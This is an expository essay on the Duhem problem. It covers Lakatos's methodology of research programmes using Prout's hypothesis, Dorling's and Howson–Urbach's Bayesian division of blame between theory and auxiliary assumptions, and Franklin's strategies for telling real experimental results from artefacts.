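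Lakatos thought scientists could keep even a degenerating programme until a rival explained what it had explained and predicted more. He also thought an experiment comes to be called "crucial" only after one side has won. Mercury's odd motion was a dull puzzle for Newton's followers for decades, and became a famous refutation only when Einstein explained it. According to Lakatos and Zahar, Foucault's experiment on light in water had little effect on the dispute between the wave and particle theories, because Fresnel's work had already decided it in favour of waves. Duhem had presented the same experiment as the point at which it became unreasonable to keep defending the particle theory.

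### Appealing against an experiment

When T and an observation conflict, Lakatos suggested stating the theory behind the observation as fully as T itself. Stas's result contradicts Prout's hypothesis only if the gas Stas weighed was pure chlorine. Suppose, as Lakatos did, that chemists purify chlorine by seventeen procedures. Calling a sample pure then assumes that it has been through all seventeen and that whatever comes through all seventeen is pure chlorine. A careful chemist can vouch for the first assumption, but the second is a theory, and people usually don't mention it when they say that a fact has refuted Prout.

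The conflict is therefore between two theories, one about atoms and one about purification. Lakatos advised trying to replace each in turn, then both, and keeping whichever combination brings the largest gain in confirmed predictions. Duhem left it to good sense to decide which assumption was wrong, whereas Lakatos's answer is to find out by seeing which replacement succeeds.

For chlorine, the procedure eventually leads to the right answer, which was to replace both theories. But in 1860 chemists had no good replacement for either, and the procedure is of little use until somebody has thought of repairs to compare.

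### Was Prout's programme progressive?

Lakatos's two main illustrations were Prout and Bohr. He described Prout's programme as making progress in "an ocean of anomalies". Its core was Prout's hypothesis, and its plan was to overthrow the analytical chemistry that supplied the contrary evidence. On this account, Stas gave up because a few stubborn cases had frustrated him, while others found the progress so far more encouraging. Lakatos concluded that there was never a rational reason to eliminate the programme.

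He called this a "rational reconstruction", meaning history rewritten to bring out the good reasons for what people did. In Lakatos's main text, Prout knows that there are anomalies and blames impure samples. Lakatos admits in a footnote that the real Prout denied there were any and claimed that chlorine weighed exactly 36. He later stated that the "Proutian programme" was not Prout's own and that what a programme contained often becomes clear only in hindsight. This weakens his test for ad hoc repairs, which depends on comparing a repair with the plan. If a historian writes the plan after learning which repair worked, that repair will always seem to belong to it.

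The programme also has few recorded successes. Lakatos wrote that Prout's theory defeated the accepted theories of purification one after another, but he named none of these victories. Prout was right about the density of hydrogen, but he calculated it without using T, so it doesn't count as a success for T. The weight that Dumas and Stas found for carbon in 1839–40 is a better example, because T required a whole number and careful new measurements gave one. But T failed for chlorine, potassium and nitrogen, and two changes of unit only weakened it. New successes between 1840 and 1910 are hard to find, and a chemist applying Lakatos's definitions in 1886 would have had to call the programme degenerating.

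William Crookes's suggestion that year that atomic weights might be averages did not change this. He was right about the averages, but he tied the idea to false new theories of how to separate the different atoms. Lakatos granted that Crookes's proposals had more content than what came before, but said that they predicted no new fact and so drop out of the reconstructed history. Lakatos's method therefore gives Crookes no credit, although he came closest to the truth at the time.

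The decisive step was the idea that atoms can differ in weight and still behave identically in every chemical reaction. Lakatos attributed it to Ernest Rutherford's school and called it a side-result of a "distant" programme, the study of radioactivity. But in an earlier footnote he listed Frederick Soddy's work on the same idea as a contribution to Prout's programme. These attributions conflict. If the idea came from outside, Prout's supporters did not rescue their theory by following their plan, but if it belongs to Prout's programme because it vindicated the core, a historian can credit any programme with whatever discovery turns out to save it.

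A plan to attack the theory of purification ought to have led chemists to try physical methods of separating atoms. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell mentioned one in 1871, though he used it to argue that all hydrogen molecules are alike. If some were slightly heavier than others, he reasoned, we could separate them into a denser gas and a lighter one, and we cannot. In fact about one hydrogen atom in 6,500 is twice as heavy as the rest, but chemists did not detect these atoms until 1931. Lakatos remarked that Prout's supporters never dreamt of building powerful centrifuges to separate elements.

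Lakatos's claim that nobody had a rational reason to eliminate the programme is easier to defend on other grounds. He held that elimination requires a better rival, and Stas did not have one. Stas called Prout's law an illusion but did not explain why so many weights lie close to whole or half numbers, as Marignac had pointed out. In 1860 chemists therefore had good reason to say that T was doing badly and some reason to keep working on it. That position is sensible, but much more modest than Lakatos's view of the episode as a "beautiful, progressive shift".

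### New facts and fitted facts

Lakatos's rule depends on what counts as a new fact. Popper, and at first Lakatos, counted a fact as new only if nobody knew it when the theory appeared. But astronomers had known about Mercury's motion for more than half a century when Einstein explained it in 1915, so by this definition it would not support his theory. Lakatos also suggested that an old fact becomes new when a theory reinterprets it, as Bohr's theory turned a pattern in hydrogen's light into a fact about the energies of orbits. This definition is too broad, since any theory can describe old facts in its own terms.

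Zahar proposed instead that a known fact can count as new if it was not part of the problem the theory's author set out to solve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes how other philosophers, including John Worrall, developed this into the idea of use-novelty. A fact is use-novel for a theory if nobody used it to build the theory. By this standard, Mercury's motion is strong evidence for general relativity, because Einstein did not adjust the theory to fit it. Lakatos accepted Zahar's change in their joint paper on Copernicus.

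Aston's work on isotopes shows why the distinction matters. A chemist who uses chlorine's atomic weight to calculate the shares of light and heavy atoms can't then count that weight as evidence for isotopes. Nickel's atomic weight was also already known, but it does support the theory, because Aston measured the shares independently and the average weight calculated from them could have differed from the known one.

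John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes both denied that a fact supports a hypothesis any better for being discovered after it. Keynes thought successful prediction impresses us because people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have other grounds for it. A thought experiment by Patrick Maher suggests that the timing can matter. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, writes down the results and adds a guess that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results beforehand, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Their lists are identical, but we have far more reason to trust the second person about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so the second person very probably has some reliable way of predicting them.

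Critics object that use-novelty makes the strength of evidence depend on a scientist's mind. Two people could propose the same theory, and the same data would support it better for the one who had not looked at them first. Worrall's version avoids some of this problem, because he asks whether the fact follows from the theory's core with natural assumptions or only with an assumption tailored to that fact. People can check this by examining the theory.

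The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a different objection, by Colin Howson. If we draw 1,000 tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and 300 are black, the obvious hypothesis is that about 30 percent of the tickets in the urn are black. The draws support this hypothesis very well, although we used them to construct it. Howson is right that data can support a hypothesis built to fit them. But here we already trust the assumption that the proportion in the urn stays the same from draw to draw. Given that assumption, we can estimate the proportion from the draws, but they do not support the assumption itself, since any number of black tickets would have given us some percentage. Similarly, someone who already believes in isotopes can use chlorine's atomic weight to work out the share of heavy atoms, but the weight gives little reason to start believing in isotopes.

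### Feyerabend's time limit

Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend (1970), in *Consolations for the Specialist*, asked how long scientists must wait before judging a programme by its record, since one that seems to be degenerating may be about to begin a long advance. Without a time limit, nobody knows when to apply Lakatos's standard, and it forbids nothing. If Lakatos sets a limit, he faces the criticism he made of Popper, because a scientist who may wait ten years can always ask why not eleven. Feyerabend concluded that Lakatos kept his standards as a "verbal ornament".

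Beta decay shows how long a programme's record can stay unclear. In this process a radioactive nucleus emits an electron, and in 1914 James Chadwick found that these electrons have a continuous range of energies, although every nucleus of a given kind should release the same amount. Some of the energy seemed to vanish. Bohr was prepared to give up the law that energy is conserved in each event, while Wolfgang Pauli proposed in 1930 that an unseen particle, the neutrino, carries off the missing energy. Pauli's idea implied a sharp upper limit to the electrons' energies, and experiments soon supported this. Yet in 1970, fourteen years after physicists had detected neutrinos, Lakatos published doubts about whether the neutrino programme had been progressive between 1936 and 1950, and he did not find the answer entirely clear even for the years after that.

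In another case, later evidence reversed a verdict reached by followers of the method. Peter Urbach argued in 1974, with Lakatos's encouragement, that the research programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with the one explaining them by heredity. In 1987 James Flynn showed that average scores had risen steeply from one generation to the next, too quickly for heredity to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as an own goal for the method, though the method does allow a degenerating programme to recover.

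Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused appraising a programme with advising people what to do. He held that people can rationally keep working on a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, just as they can rationally take a risky bet, as long as they don't deceive themselves about the risk. He asked only that people publicly record each side's successes and failures and that nobody deny a poor record.

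This reply gives the standard some content. If a programme's last five repairs predicted nothing, anyone who says it is doing well is wrong, and others can point this out. But Lakatos went further and wrote that journals should refuse papers that merely defend a degenerating programme, and that foundations should refuse to fund it. Editors and foundations have to make these decisions by a certain date, so they again face Feyerabend's question of how long to wait. Lakatos conceded that the decisions require common sense, and compared the people who make them to a jury that a judge has directed to consider whether a programme is progressing. This is more definite than Duhem's good sense because it specifies what to consider, but jurors can still disagree. Following the rule strictly in the 1880s would have ended support for any further work on Prout's hypothesis.

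The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a standard that only appraises to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them. It finds no developed answer to Feyerabend in his correspondence with Lakatos, and considers the problem still open.

### Deciding before the record is complete

Lakatos offers some guidance for choosing between T and an anomaly today. If the defenders of T blame an auxiliary assumption, they should name its replacement and state in advance what else the replacement predicts. They get no credit for a repair that only makes T vaguer, or for results they used to design the repair. When both sides have a record of repairs, anyone can compare the records.

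Lakatos's method gives no answer when the anomaly is the first one, because there are no repairs to assess. It also sets no deadline for deciding, so researchers have to set one by weighing the harm of waiting against the harm of being wrong. Those who can wait may work on both sides at once, as Lakatos recommended. A chemist in 1886 who had to calculate how much chlorine a reaction needed could not wait, but could safely use Stas's atomic weight of 35.46 without taking a position on Prout's hypothesis. The later discovery of isotopes explained that figure and left it almost unchanged. In other cases the decision depends on whether the theory is true, and keeping both options open does not help.

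Lakatos also admitted that his rules alone do not connect progress with truth. A programme could keep predicting new facts correctly and still have a false core, as Bohr's did. He thought we can treat progress as a sign of truth only if we also assume that successful predictions tend to come from theories closer to the truth, and he regarded that assumption as a conjecture. Howson and Urbach later claimed that probability theory can justify what is sound in his method.

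## Dorling, Howson and Urbach: dividing the blame with Bayes's theorem

Lakatos said that attempts to describe science with probabilities had been "degenerating for a long time" (quoted in Hartmann 2024, *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*). Two of his students, Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, nevertheless became leading Bayesians, philosophers who hold that scientists should revise their degrees of belief by Bayes's theorem. They modelled their work on a calculation that Jon Dorling of the University of Amsterdam published in 1979.

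Dorling wanted to explain why physicists and astronomers have often celebrated a precise prediction that came true but treated a similar prediction that failed as a minor discrepancy. This habit looks like dogmatism, and he asked whether a reasonable person with the beliefs of the time would have done the same. His method applies even to a first anomaly, when there are no repairs to compare.

### The Moon's acceleration

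Astronomers had compared records of ancient eclipses with modern observations and found that the Moon seems to go round the Earth slightly faster as the centuries pass. In 1787 Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory implies an acceleration of this size, because the pull of the planets slowly changes the shape of the Earth's orbit. Astronomers regarded this as a triumph. In 1853 John Couch Adams found that Laplace had left out part of the calculation, and that the theory accounts for only about half of the acceleration. Few astronomers lost confidence in Newton's theory. Dorling considered the episode close to a controlled experiment because the observations were the same throughout.

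T is the part of Newton's theory that both men used, and A is the assumption that nothing alters the Earth's rotation enough to matter. Astronomers needed A because they measured time by the Earth's rotation. If the tides slow that rotation, the days grow longer, and the Moon travels further in each of them without speeding up. Once Adams had corrected the mathematics, T and A together contradicted the observed acceleration, E. Astronomers came to blame A, and still attribute the difference to tidal friction.

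Dorling supposed that a typical astronomer of the time gave T a prior probability of 0.9 and A a prior probability of 0.6. He treated the two as independent, so the prior probability of each combination is a simple product. He also needed the chance of E under each combination. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, sets out the calculation step by step. Counting cases, as with the smoke alarm, gives the same result:

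| Combination | Prior probability | Chance of E | Cases of E in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.36 | 0.05 | 1,800 |
| T false, A true | 0.06 | 0.001 | 6 |
| T false, A false | 0.04 | 0.05 | 200 |

If A is false, some neglected influence is at work. Dorling put the chance that it would produce an acceleration of the right sign and size, to within 10 percent, at 1 in 20, whether or not T is true. If A is true and T is false, a rival to Newton's theory has to produce the acceleration by itself. Dorling thought that only about 2 percent of the belief in such rivals belonged to theories that would make the Moon speed up by roughly the right amount. These would again have a 1 in 20 chance of matching the observed figure, so the probability of the observed acceleration in this case is 1/50 × 1/20 = 0.001.

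E happens in 2,006 of the 100,000 cases. T is true in 1,800 of them, so its posterior probability is 0.897. A is true in only 6, so its posterior probability is 0.003. The failed prediction barely changes the astronomer's confidence in T but almost refutes A, which the astronomer initially thought more likely true than false.

Before Adams, astronomers believed that T and A together predicted E. We can represent their situation by changing only the first row of the table, so that the chance of E is 1 and the number of cases is 54,000. T is then true in 55,800 of the 56,006 cases and A is true in 54,006, so the posterior probability of T is 0.996 and that of A is 0.964.

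These changes are easier to compare as odds. The supposed success raises the odds of T from 9 to about 271, a factor of 30, while the failure lowers them from 9 to 8.74, a factor of 1.03. About 115 such failures would cancel one such success, provided each involved a different auxiliary assumption and the other numbers stayed the same. Lakatos had observed that a programme can make progress amid anomalies if it has an occasional success. Dorling's calculation gives a reason for this, at least in cases that resemble the Moon's.

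### A bet against Tycho

Someone might accept all these starting probabilities and still refuse to revise them by Bayes's theorem. Dorling (1982) argued in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* that such a person will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

In his example, the astronomer Tycho Brahe considers only two theories, his own, T, and that of Copernicus, and gives them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. A new telescope will soon show whether E is true, where E is the claim that the mountains on the Moon stand upright. Copernicus's theory implies E, while Tycho thinks E has a probability of 1/4 if T is true. He therefore gives E a probability of 1/2, and E and T together a probability of 1/6. If he learns that E is true, Bayes's theorem requires him to lower the probability of T from 2/3 to 1/3, but his opponent knows that Tycho will keep it at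 2/3.

The opponent bets $100 at 5 to 1 that E and T are both true, and $200 at even odds that E is false. If E is false, he loses $100 and wins $200. If E is true, he loses the $200 and then bets another $200 that T is false, at 2 to 1, which is fair given Tycho's unchanged opinion. If T is true, he wins $500 on the first bet and loses $200 on the new one. If T is false, he loses $100 on the first bet and wins $400 on the new one. He ends up $100 ahead in every case.

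The trick works only if the opponent knows in advance how Tycho will depart from the theorem. It gives a reason to revise beliefs consistently, but doesn't show which beliefs to start with.

### The rivals' share

Dorling's result would be worth little if it depended on his exact numbers, because nobody knows exactly how a nineteenth-century astronomer would have bet. In 1982 he found that it depends on fewer of them than he had thought. The factor of 1/20 cancels because it appears in every row of the table where E is possible. A prediction's precision makes no difference in this kind of failure, though it matters a great deal when the prediction succeeds, because a precise success is hard to get by luck.

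The number that matters most is the 1/50, the rivals' share, r. This is the fraction of belief in the alternatives to T that goes to alternatives which would predict the anomaly with A still true. Without the factor of 1/20, the three remaining rows have these weights:

- T true, A false: p(T) × p(not-A)
- T false, A true: r × p(not-T) × p(A)
- T false, A false: p(not-T) × p(not-A)

To get the new odds of T, we divide the weight of the row in which T is true by the sum of the other two. To get the new odds of A, we do the same with the row in which A is true. After simplifying,

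new odds of T = o(T) ÷ (1 + r × o(A))

new odds of A = r × p(not-T) × o(A)

For the Moon, o(T) is 9, o(A) is 1.5 and r is 1/50. The new odds of T are 9 ÷ 1.03, or 8.74, and the new odds of A are 1/50 × 0.1 × 1.5, or 0.003, as before.

One might expect the more probable of the two to come off better. Dorling tested this by reversing the priors, so that T starts at 0.6 and A at 0.9. With r still at 1/50, T falls only to 0.56 and A falls to 0.067. An assumption that the astronomer was 90 percent sure of takes nearly all the blame, and a theory that he only slightly favoured takes hardly any. Larger values of r change the result:

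| r | T, from 0.9 | A, from 0.6 | T, from 0.6 | A, from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.003 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |

The reason is that after E at least one of T and A is false. If A is true, T must be false and some rival must explain E. When hardly any rival can, this possibility has very little weight, even if the astronomer trusted A strongly. Comparing the weights for "T true, A false" and "T false, A true" shows that T ends up more probable than A if o(T) is greater than r × o(A). At r = 1/50, A would have to start with fifty times the odds of T for the two to end up equally probable.

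In the formula for T, r is multiplied by o(A), so very strong evidence for A can lower T substantially even when r is small. Dorling thought that the odds of an auxiliary assumption seldom exceed about 9. When he raised the probability of A to 0.99 (odds of 99) and left T at 0.9, T fell to 0.75 and A to 0.165. A still took most of the blame, but the fall in T was no longer negligible. The odds of A could be higher still for an instrument that has passed thousands of tests, and a small r alone would not then protect the theory.

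Dorling based his estimate of r on physics rather than on a count of theories. Most serious rivals to Newton's theory had equations that work equally well forwards and backwards in time, which give no reason for the Moon to keep speeding up. Theories in which gravity takes time to travel could produce an acceleration, but Laplace had shown that one attractive class of them made it far too large unless gravity travelled enormously faster than light. Dorling also set aside some belief for rivals that nobody had thought of, and considered 2 percent generous. That allowance is the least secure part of the estimate, since nobody can say what an unknown theory would predict.

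### When a rival predicts the result

In a test designed to decide between T and one major rival, the rival predicts the result that T and A rule out. Then r is close to 1 and the formulas become

new odds of T = p(not-A) × o(T)

new odds of A = p(not-T) × o(A)

The probability of each claim now depends on how much doubt there was about the other, and the claim that was more probable at the start remains the more probable of the two. The smoke alarm was a case of this kind, because a dead battery guarantees silence even if the button works.

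Dorling thought that r is usually small in the established physical sciences and large in the social sciences, where people can easily find a plausible rival that predicts the anomalous result. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism, but they rose. Almost every rival economic theory would have predicted a rise. A Marxist would therefore have had much less justification for blaming an auxiliary assumption than astronomers had in the case of the Moon. The contrast between whole fields is too sweeping, but one can estimate r for a particular anomaly in any field.

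### Near misses and perfect scores

The calculation so far depends on the assumption that if A is false, E is equally likely whether T is true or false. This is reasonable if an unknown disturbance could produce almost any result. The assumption fails when E contradicts the exact prediction but still fits T better than it fits any rival theory.

Dorling's example is the Einstein–de Haas experiment. If magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents, magnetising an iron rod should make it turn. The rod does turn, but the effect differs from the prediction by a factor of two. Einstein and de Haas reported the size they had expected, and the discrepancy appeared only in later experiments. Physicists could find no mistake in the simple calculation and no disturbance that would explain the factor of two, yet they took the result as strong evidence for the currents. Relativistic quantum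 mechanics later explained the discrepancy.

Suppose that the odds against a mysterious extra cause were 1,000 to 1, and that without such currents a result like this had a probability of 1 in 10,000. If T and the mysterious cause together make the result nearly certain, the result is about ten times as probable if T is true as if T is false, so the failed prediction raises the odds of T about tenfold. Dorling assumed this near-certainty, which seems generous, since an unknown cause could have changed the effect by any amount. If the probability were 1 in 10 instead, the result would not raise the odds of T. The example shows that a failed prediction can support a theory, but not that this one strongly supported T.

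Conversely, a successful prediction can make a theory less probable. Suppose that defenders of extrasensory perception (ESP) predict that in ideal psychological conditions, with cheating excluded, a subject will guess every card correctly. At a famous laboratory, a subject then guesses 1,000 out of 1,000 cards correctly. Dorling thought that this would discredit ESP, because its defenders admit that ideal conditions almost never occur, while cheating would easily explain a perfect score. If ideal conditions have a probability of 1 in 1,000 and cheats would produce such a score 1 time in 20, the odds of ESP fall by a factor of 50.

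Dorling found the same reasoning in physics. Robert Dicke favoured a rival to general relativity which predicted that Mercury's orbit would turn about 5 seconds of arc per century less than Einstein's theory required. The accepted measurement agreed with Einstein. Dicke replied that astronomers had always had to revise such figures, that the next revision would probably be several seconds, and that known disturbances suggested it would be downwards. Exact agreement with the current figure was therefore slightly suspicious. Dorling judged the reasoning valid, although laser measurements of the distance to the Moon later counted against Dicke's theory. The argument requires A, here the accuracy of the astronomers' figure, to be more likely false than true, and people who dislike a result can easily persuade themselves that it is.

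### Two experiments that disagree

Two instruments sometimes give conflicting results. During the solar eclipse of 1919, astronomers at Sobral in Brazil photographed stars near the Sun through two telescopes. The smaller telescope's results agreed with Einstein's prediction of how much the Sun bends starlight, and the larger telescope's were closer to Newton's. The conflict showed that at least one telescope had not worked as expected, so the two theories should be compared by how well each explains the particular way it failed. The Sun's heat could have distorted the mirror that served the larger telescope, which would have shifted its images towards Newton's values. It was hard to think of anything that would have shifted the smaller telescope's images from Newton's values to Einstein's, so the two results together favoured Einstein.

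Dorling used numbers to analyze a later conflict. Quantum theory predicts that measurements on certain pairs of particles will be correlated more strongly than any local hidden variable theory allows. In such theories, each particle carries definite properties, and a measurement in one place cannot affect a particle elsewhere. Richard Holt's experiment did not find these stronger correlations, but John Clauser's did.

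To make the outcome as paradoxical as possible, Dorling assumed that both men hoped to refute quantum theory and trusted Holt's apparatus more than Clauser's. He suspected this was close to the truth. Let T be quantum theory, with a prior probability of 0.45, and let A be the assumption that Holt's apparatus was sensitive enough to detect the correlations, with a prior of 0.8. The hidden variable theories predict Holt's result, and a faulty apparatus would also produce it, because noise would hide any correlations. With r = 1, the odds of T fall from 0.82 to 0.2 × 0.82 = 0.16, a probability of 0.14.

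Holt seemed to have the result he wanted, but he did not publish it. Dorling explained this by a fall in the odds of A from 4 to 0.55 × 4 = 2.2, a probability of 0.69, which left a 31 percent chance that the experiment had not tested anything. The result agreed with Holt's own theory but made his apparatus less trustworthy, because a faulty apparatus would have produced the same result.

Now suppose that Clauser's apparatus has only an even chance of working, and that correlations like those it showed would arise by chance 1 percent of the time. If quantum theory is true, the probability of this result is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.505. If quantum theory is false, it is 0.01. The odds that quantum theory is true therefore rise by a factor of 50.5, from 0.16 to 8.3, and its probability rises from 0.14 to 0.89. The probability that Clauser's apparatus works rises from 0.5 to 0.94, and the probability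 that Holt's apparatus works falls to about 0.09 (Dorling printed 7 percent, but his assumptions give 8.6 percent).

A preliminary result from the less trusted apparatus thus outweighs a firmer result from the more trusted one, even though the preliminary result counts against the theory both men preferred. This follows because many faults can hide a correlation, while Dorling assumed that almost none can create one. If a faulty version of Clauser's apparatus had a 20 percent chance of showing false correlations, his result would raise the probability of T only to about 0.48. An experimenter in his position would therefore need to find out how often the apparatus shows false correlations. Later experiments have repeatedly agreed with quantum theory, and Clauser shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics for his part in this work.

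### Prout's hypothesis

Howson and Urbach (2005) applied Dorling's method to Prout's hypothesis in *Scientific reasoning*, first published in 1989. T is again the claim about whole multiples, A is the assumption that chemists measured the weights accurately enough, and E is the figure of 35.83 for chlorine. Howson and Urbach judged that chemists such as Prout and Thomson were fairly sure of T and less sure of A, but still thought A more likely true than false, so they again chose priors of 0.9 for T and 0.6 for A. Given E, the probability of T falls to 0.878 and that of A to 0.073, so it was reasonable for Prout and Thomson to keep the hypothesis and blame the measurements. If T starts at 0.7 instead, the posteriors are 0.65 for T and 0.21 for A.

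These figures follow if the probability of E is 0.02 when T is true and A is false, and 0.01 whenever T is false. The value of 0.01 makes sense because, if atomic weights can be any number, the probability that one falls within a particular hundredth of a unit is about 0.01. It also makes sense for the other value to be higher, since a poor measurement of a whole-number weight is somewhat more likely to give a figure fairly close to a whole number.

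The probability of E is then 0.02 × p(not-A) if T is true and 0.01 if T is false, so

new odds of T = 2 × p(not-A) × o(T)

With A at 0.6 this gives odds of 2 × 0.4 × 9 = 7.2, or a probability of 0.878. The calculation looks like the one for the Moon and starts from the same priors, but here T survives mostly because chemists were sure of it and unsure of their measurements. Newton's rivals could not explain the Moon's acceleration any better than Newton could, whereas Prout's opponents had no trouble with chlorine, because someone who thinks that atomic weights follow no rule can accept 35.83 as readily as any other number.

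Confidence in the measurements did not stay at 0.6. In 1833 the London chemist Edward Turner reported in *Experimental Researches on Atomic Weights* that many of Thomson's experiments contradicted one another, and that Thomson's weights for silver and chlorine were unacceptable. Marignac and Stas then measured chlorine far more carefully. Raising the prior for A and leaving everything else alone shows what the same calculation implies for later chemists:

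| Prior for A | Posterior for T | Posterior for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.84 |

By Stas's time, a chemist who trusted the best measurements should have given T up, even if he had started 90 percent sure of it. Stas's own figure of 35.46 counts further against T. It lies almost midway between two whole numbers, so poor measurement of a whole number no longer explains it better than chance does. Without the factor of 2, the posteriors for T in the last two rows fall to 0.31 and 0.08. On Howson and Urbach's model, chemists had good reason by 1860 to stop believing Prout's hypothesis, though not necessarily to stop working on it. Lakatos, by contrast, held that there was never a rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme. In the model's terms, Marignac, who suspected a constant impurity in the compounds, in effect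 gave A a lower probability than Stas did.

A more serious problem is that A omits Dalton's postulate of equal atoms, where the main fault lay. Howson and Urbach's calculation therefore places the blame on the accuracy of the measurements. Bayes's theorem can divide blame only among the assumptions included in the calculation.

A chemist could have guarded against this by letting A cover everything needed for the prediction, including assumptions he had not identified. Suppose he was 99 percent sure of the measurements but allowed a 10 percent chance that something else was wrong. A then has a probability of 0.99 × 0.9, or 0.89, and with Howson and Urbach's other numbers T falls to 0.66 instead of 0.15. That would have been closer to the truth, but no evidence available in 1860 would have justified allowing 10 percent rather than 1.

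The prior of 0.9 for T is also doubtful. It may suit Prout, Thomson and some of their British colleagues, but *The Duhem Problem* points out that chemists on the Continent were sceptical from the start. For someone who began at 0.3, the figure of 35.83 would have lowered the probability of T to 0.26 and left that of A at 0.45. Howson and Urbach took the model's agreement with Prout's and Thomson's behaviour as a sign that it is "essentially correct", but with different priors it agrees equally well with their opponents' behaviour.

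### Dorling's conditions

Dorling did not mean his calculations to justify ignoring refutations in general. At the end of the 1979 paper, in a passage quoted in *The Duhem Problem*, he wrote that he meant to attack the "cavalier attitude" of Lakatos, Feyerabend and some followers of the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. He thought that attitude was justified only when T is substantially more probable than one half and no plausible rival to T readily explains the anomaly.

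His later formulas show that the condition about rivals bears on whether to blame T for the anomaly, and the condition about T's probability on whether to believe T at all. If r is small, A takes the blame even when T is improbable. With T at 0.3, A at 0.6 and r at 1/50, T falls only to 0.29, while A falls to 0.02. But T was already unlikely before the anomaly, so someone who went on relying on it would need some other justification.

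Newton's theory met both conditions when Adams published his correction. Prout's hypothesis met at most the probability condition, and only for chemists who already believed it. A theory can stop meeting the rivals condition without any new observation. Once Einstein had explained Mercury's orbit, astronomers could no longer excuse Newton's theory by saying that its rivals did no better.

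## Franklin: when an experimental result has earned belief

Dorling's calculation requires a probability for A. When A includes the claim that an instrument works, experimenters have to find out how likely that is, and they spend much of their time doing so. Allan Franklin described their methods in *The Neglect of Experiment* (1986) and *Experiment, Right or Wrong* (1990). He wanted to know how physicists can tell a correct result from an artefact, an effect produced by the apparatus, before they agree on the theory that the result bears on. If they could judge an apparatus only by whether its results agreed with T, no experiment could count against T.

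In 1981 the philosopher Ian Hacking asked why we trust microscopes. People kept trusting the images after Ernst Abbe changed the theory of how a microscope forms them, so their trust can't have come from that theory alone. Hacking gave two reasons for this trust. Biologists can intervene, for example by injecting fluid into a cell and watching it change shape as they expected. The same pattern of dots also appears in cells under microscopes that work on quite different physical principles, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if the dots were artefacts.

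### The strategies and what they assume

Franklin agreed with Hacking but thought his answer was incomplete. Astronomers can't inject anything into the rings of Saturn, and sometimes only one kind of instrument exists. So Franklin collected more strategies from published experiments. The table combines Hacking's two strategies with the list in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), whose original version Franklin wrote. It also adds blind analysis, now common in particle physics.

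| Strategy | Example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration: showing that an instrument gives the right answer where the answer is already known | A new spectrometer reproduces the known spectrum of hydrogen | The known case resembles the new one |
| Reproducing artefacts known to be present | Chemists put a sample in oil, and the oil's own spectrum appears on top of the sample's | The same |
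| Intervening | A biologist stains a cell, and it changes colour under the microscope | The expected change doesn't depend on T |
| Ruling out other sources of error | Scientists attributed signals to electric discharges in Saturn's rings after excluding faulty telemetry, lightning and dust | The list of possible errors is complete |
| Using the pattern of the results | The spots of light Galileo saw near Jupiter went into eclipse and moved as moons would | No fault would produce that pattern |
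| Relying on a theory of the instrument | Physicists trust the electron microscope partly because they trust the theory behind it | The theory of the instrument |
| Relying on a theory of the phenomenon | Two experiments measured the mass of the W particle within 3 percent of the predicted value | T itself, or a theory close to it |
| Statistical argument | A bump in a graph is too large to be a chance fluctuation | A correct account of the background |
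| Independent confirmation | Optical and electron microscopes show the same dots | The instruments don't share a fault |
| Blind analysis | Analysts settle their method before they look at the data that contain the answer | They hid the right data |

All of these strategies assume something, but when an observation conflicts with T, the reasoning is circular only if they assume T or something that depends on it. Relying on a theory of the phenomenon is the strategy most prone to this circularity. It helped physicists accept the W particle, whose measured mass agreed with the theory. But when the observation contradicts T, the same strategy merely counts T's probability a second time.

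A theory of the instrument causes trouble only if it overlaps with T. Suppose someone uses a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated. The thermometer works only if mercury expands when heated, so the test assumes part of what it is meant to establish. Franklin and his colleagues pointed out that this is easily fixed by calibrating the mercury thermometer against one that uses the pressure of a gas kept at constant volume.

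Theory can also influence a result through the experiment's design, where it is harder to notice. In the 1970s, physicists were studying collisions in which a neutrino turns into a muon, a heavier relative of the electron. They set one detector to record an event only if a muon came out. The historian Peter Galison noted that this setting would have excluded every example of a new kind of collision, the neutral current, in which no muon appears. Calibrating the detector more carefully on muons would not have fixed this. The physicists changed the setting once theorists had persuaded them that neutral currents were worth looking for.

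Statistical arguments protect only against chance, not against other sources of error such as a faulty detector. Particle physicists in the 1960s accepted a bump on a graph as a new particle if it rose three standard deviations above the background (a standard deviation measures the usual size of chance fluctuations). A fluctuation that large has a probability of 0.27 percent at any one point. But a thousand points will contain two or three of them on average, and physicists were plotting many graphs, so they raised the requirement to four standard deviations, where the probability is 0.0064 percent.

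Blind analysis protects against a different danger, that analysts will adjust their method until it gives the answer they want. It applies only to the question they chose beforehand. Physicists on the MiniBooNE experiment looked for evidence of an additional kind of neutrino and at first reported none in the part of the data they had kept hidden. In *Neutrino Mistakes*, Goodman (2019) suggests that later data looked much the same, but that some physicists now counted an excess outside the hidden region as a possible signal.

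### The 17-keV neutrino

In 1985 John Simpson reported a new, surprisingly heavy neutrino. It does not exist, but at one point most of Franklin's strategies seemed to support the result.

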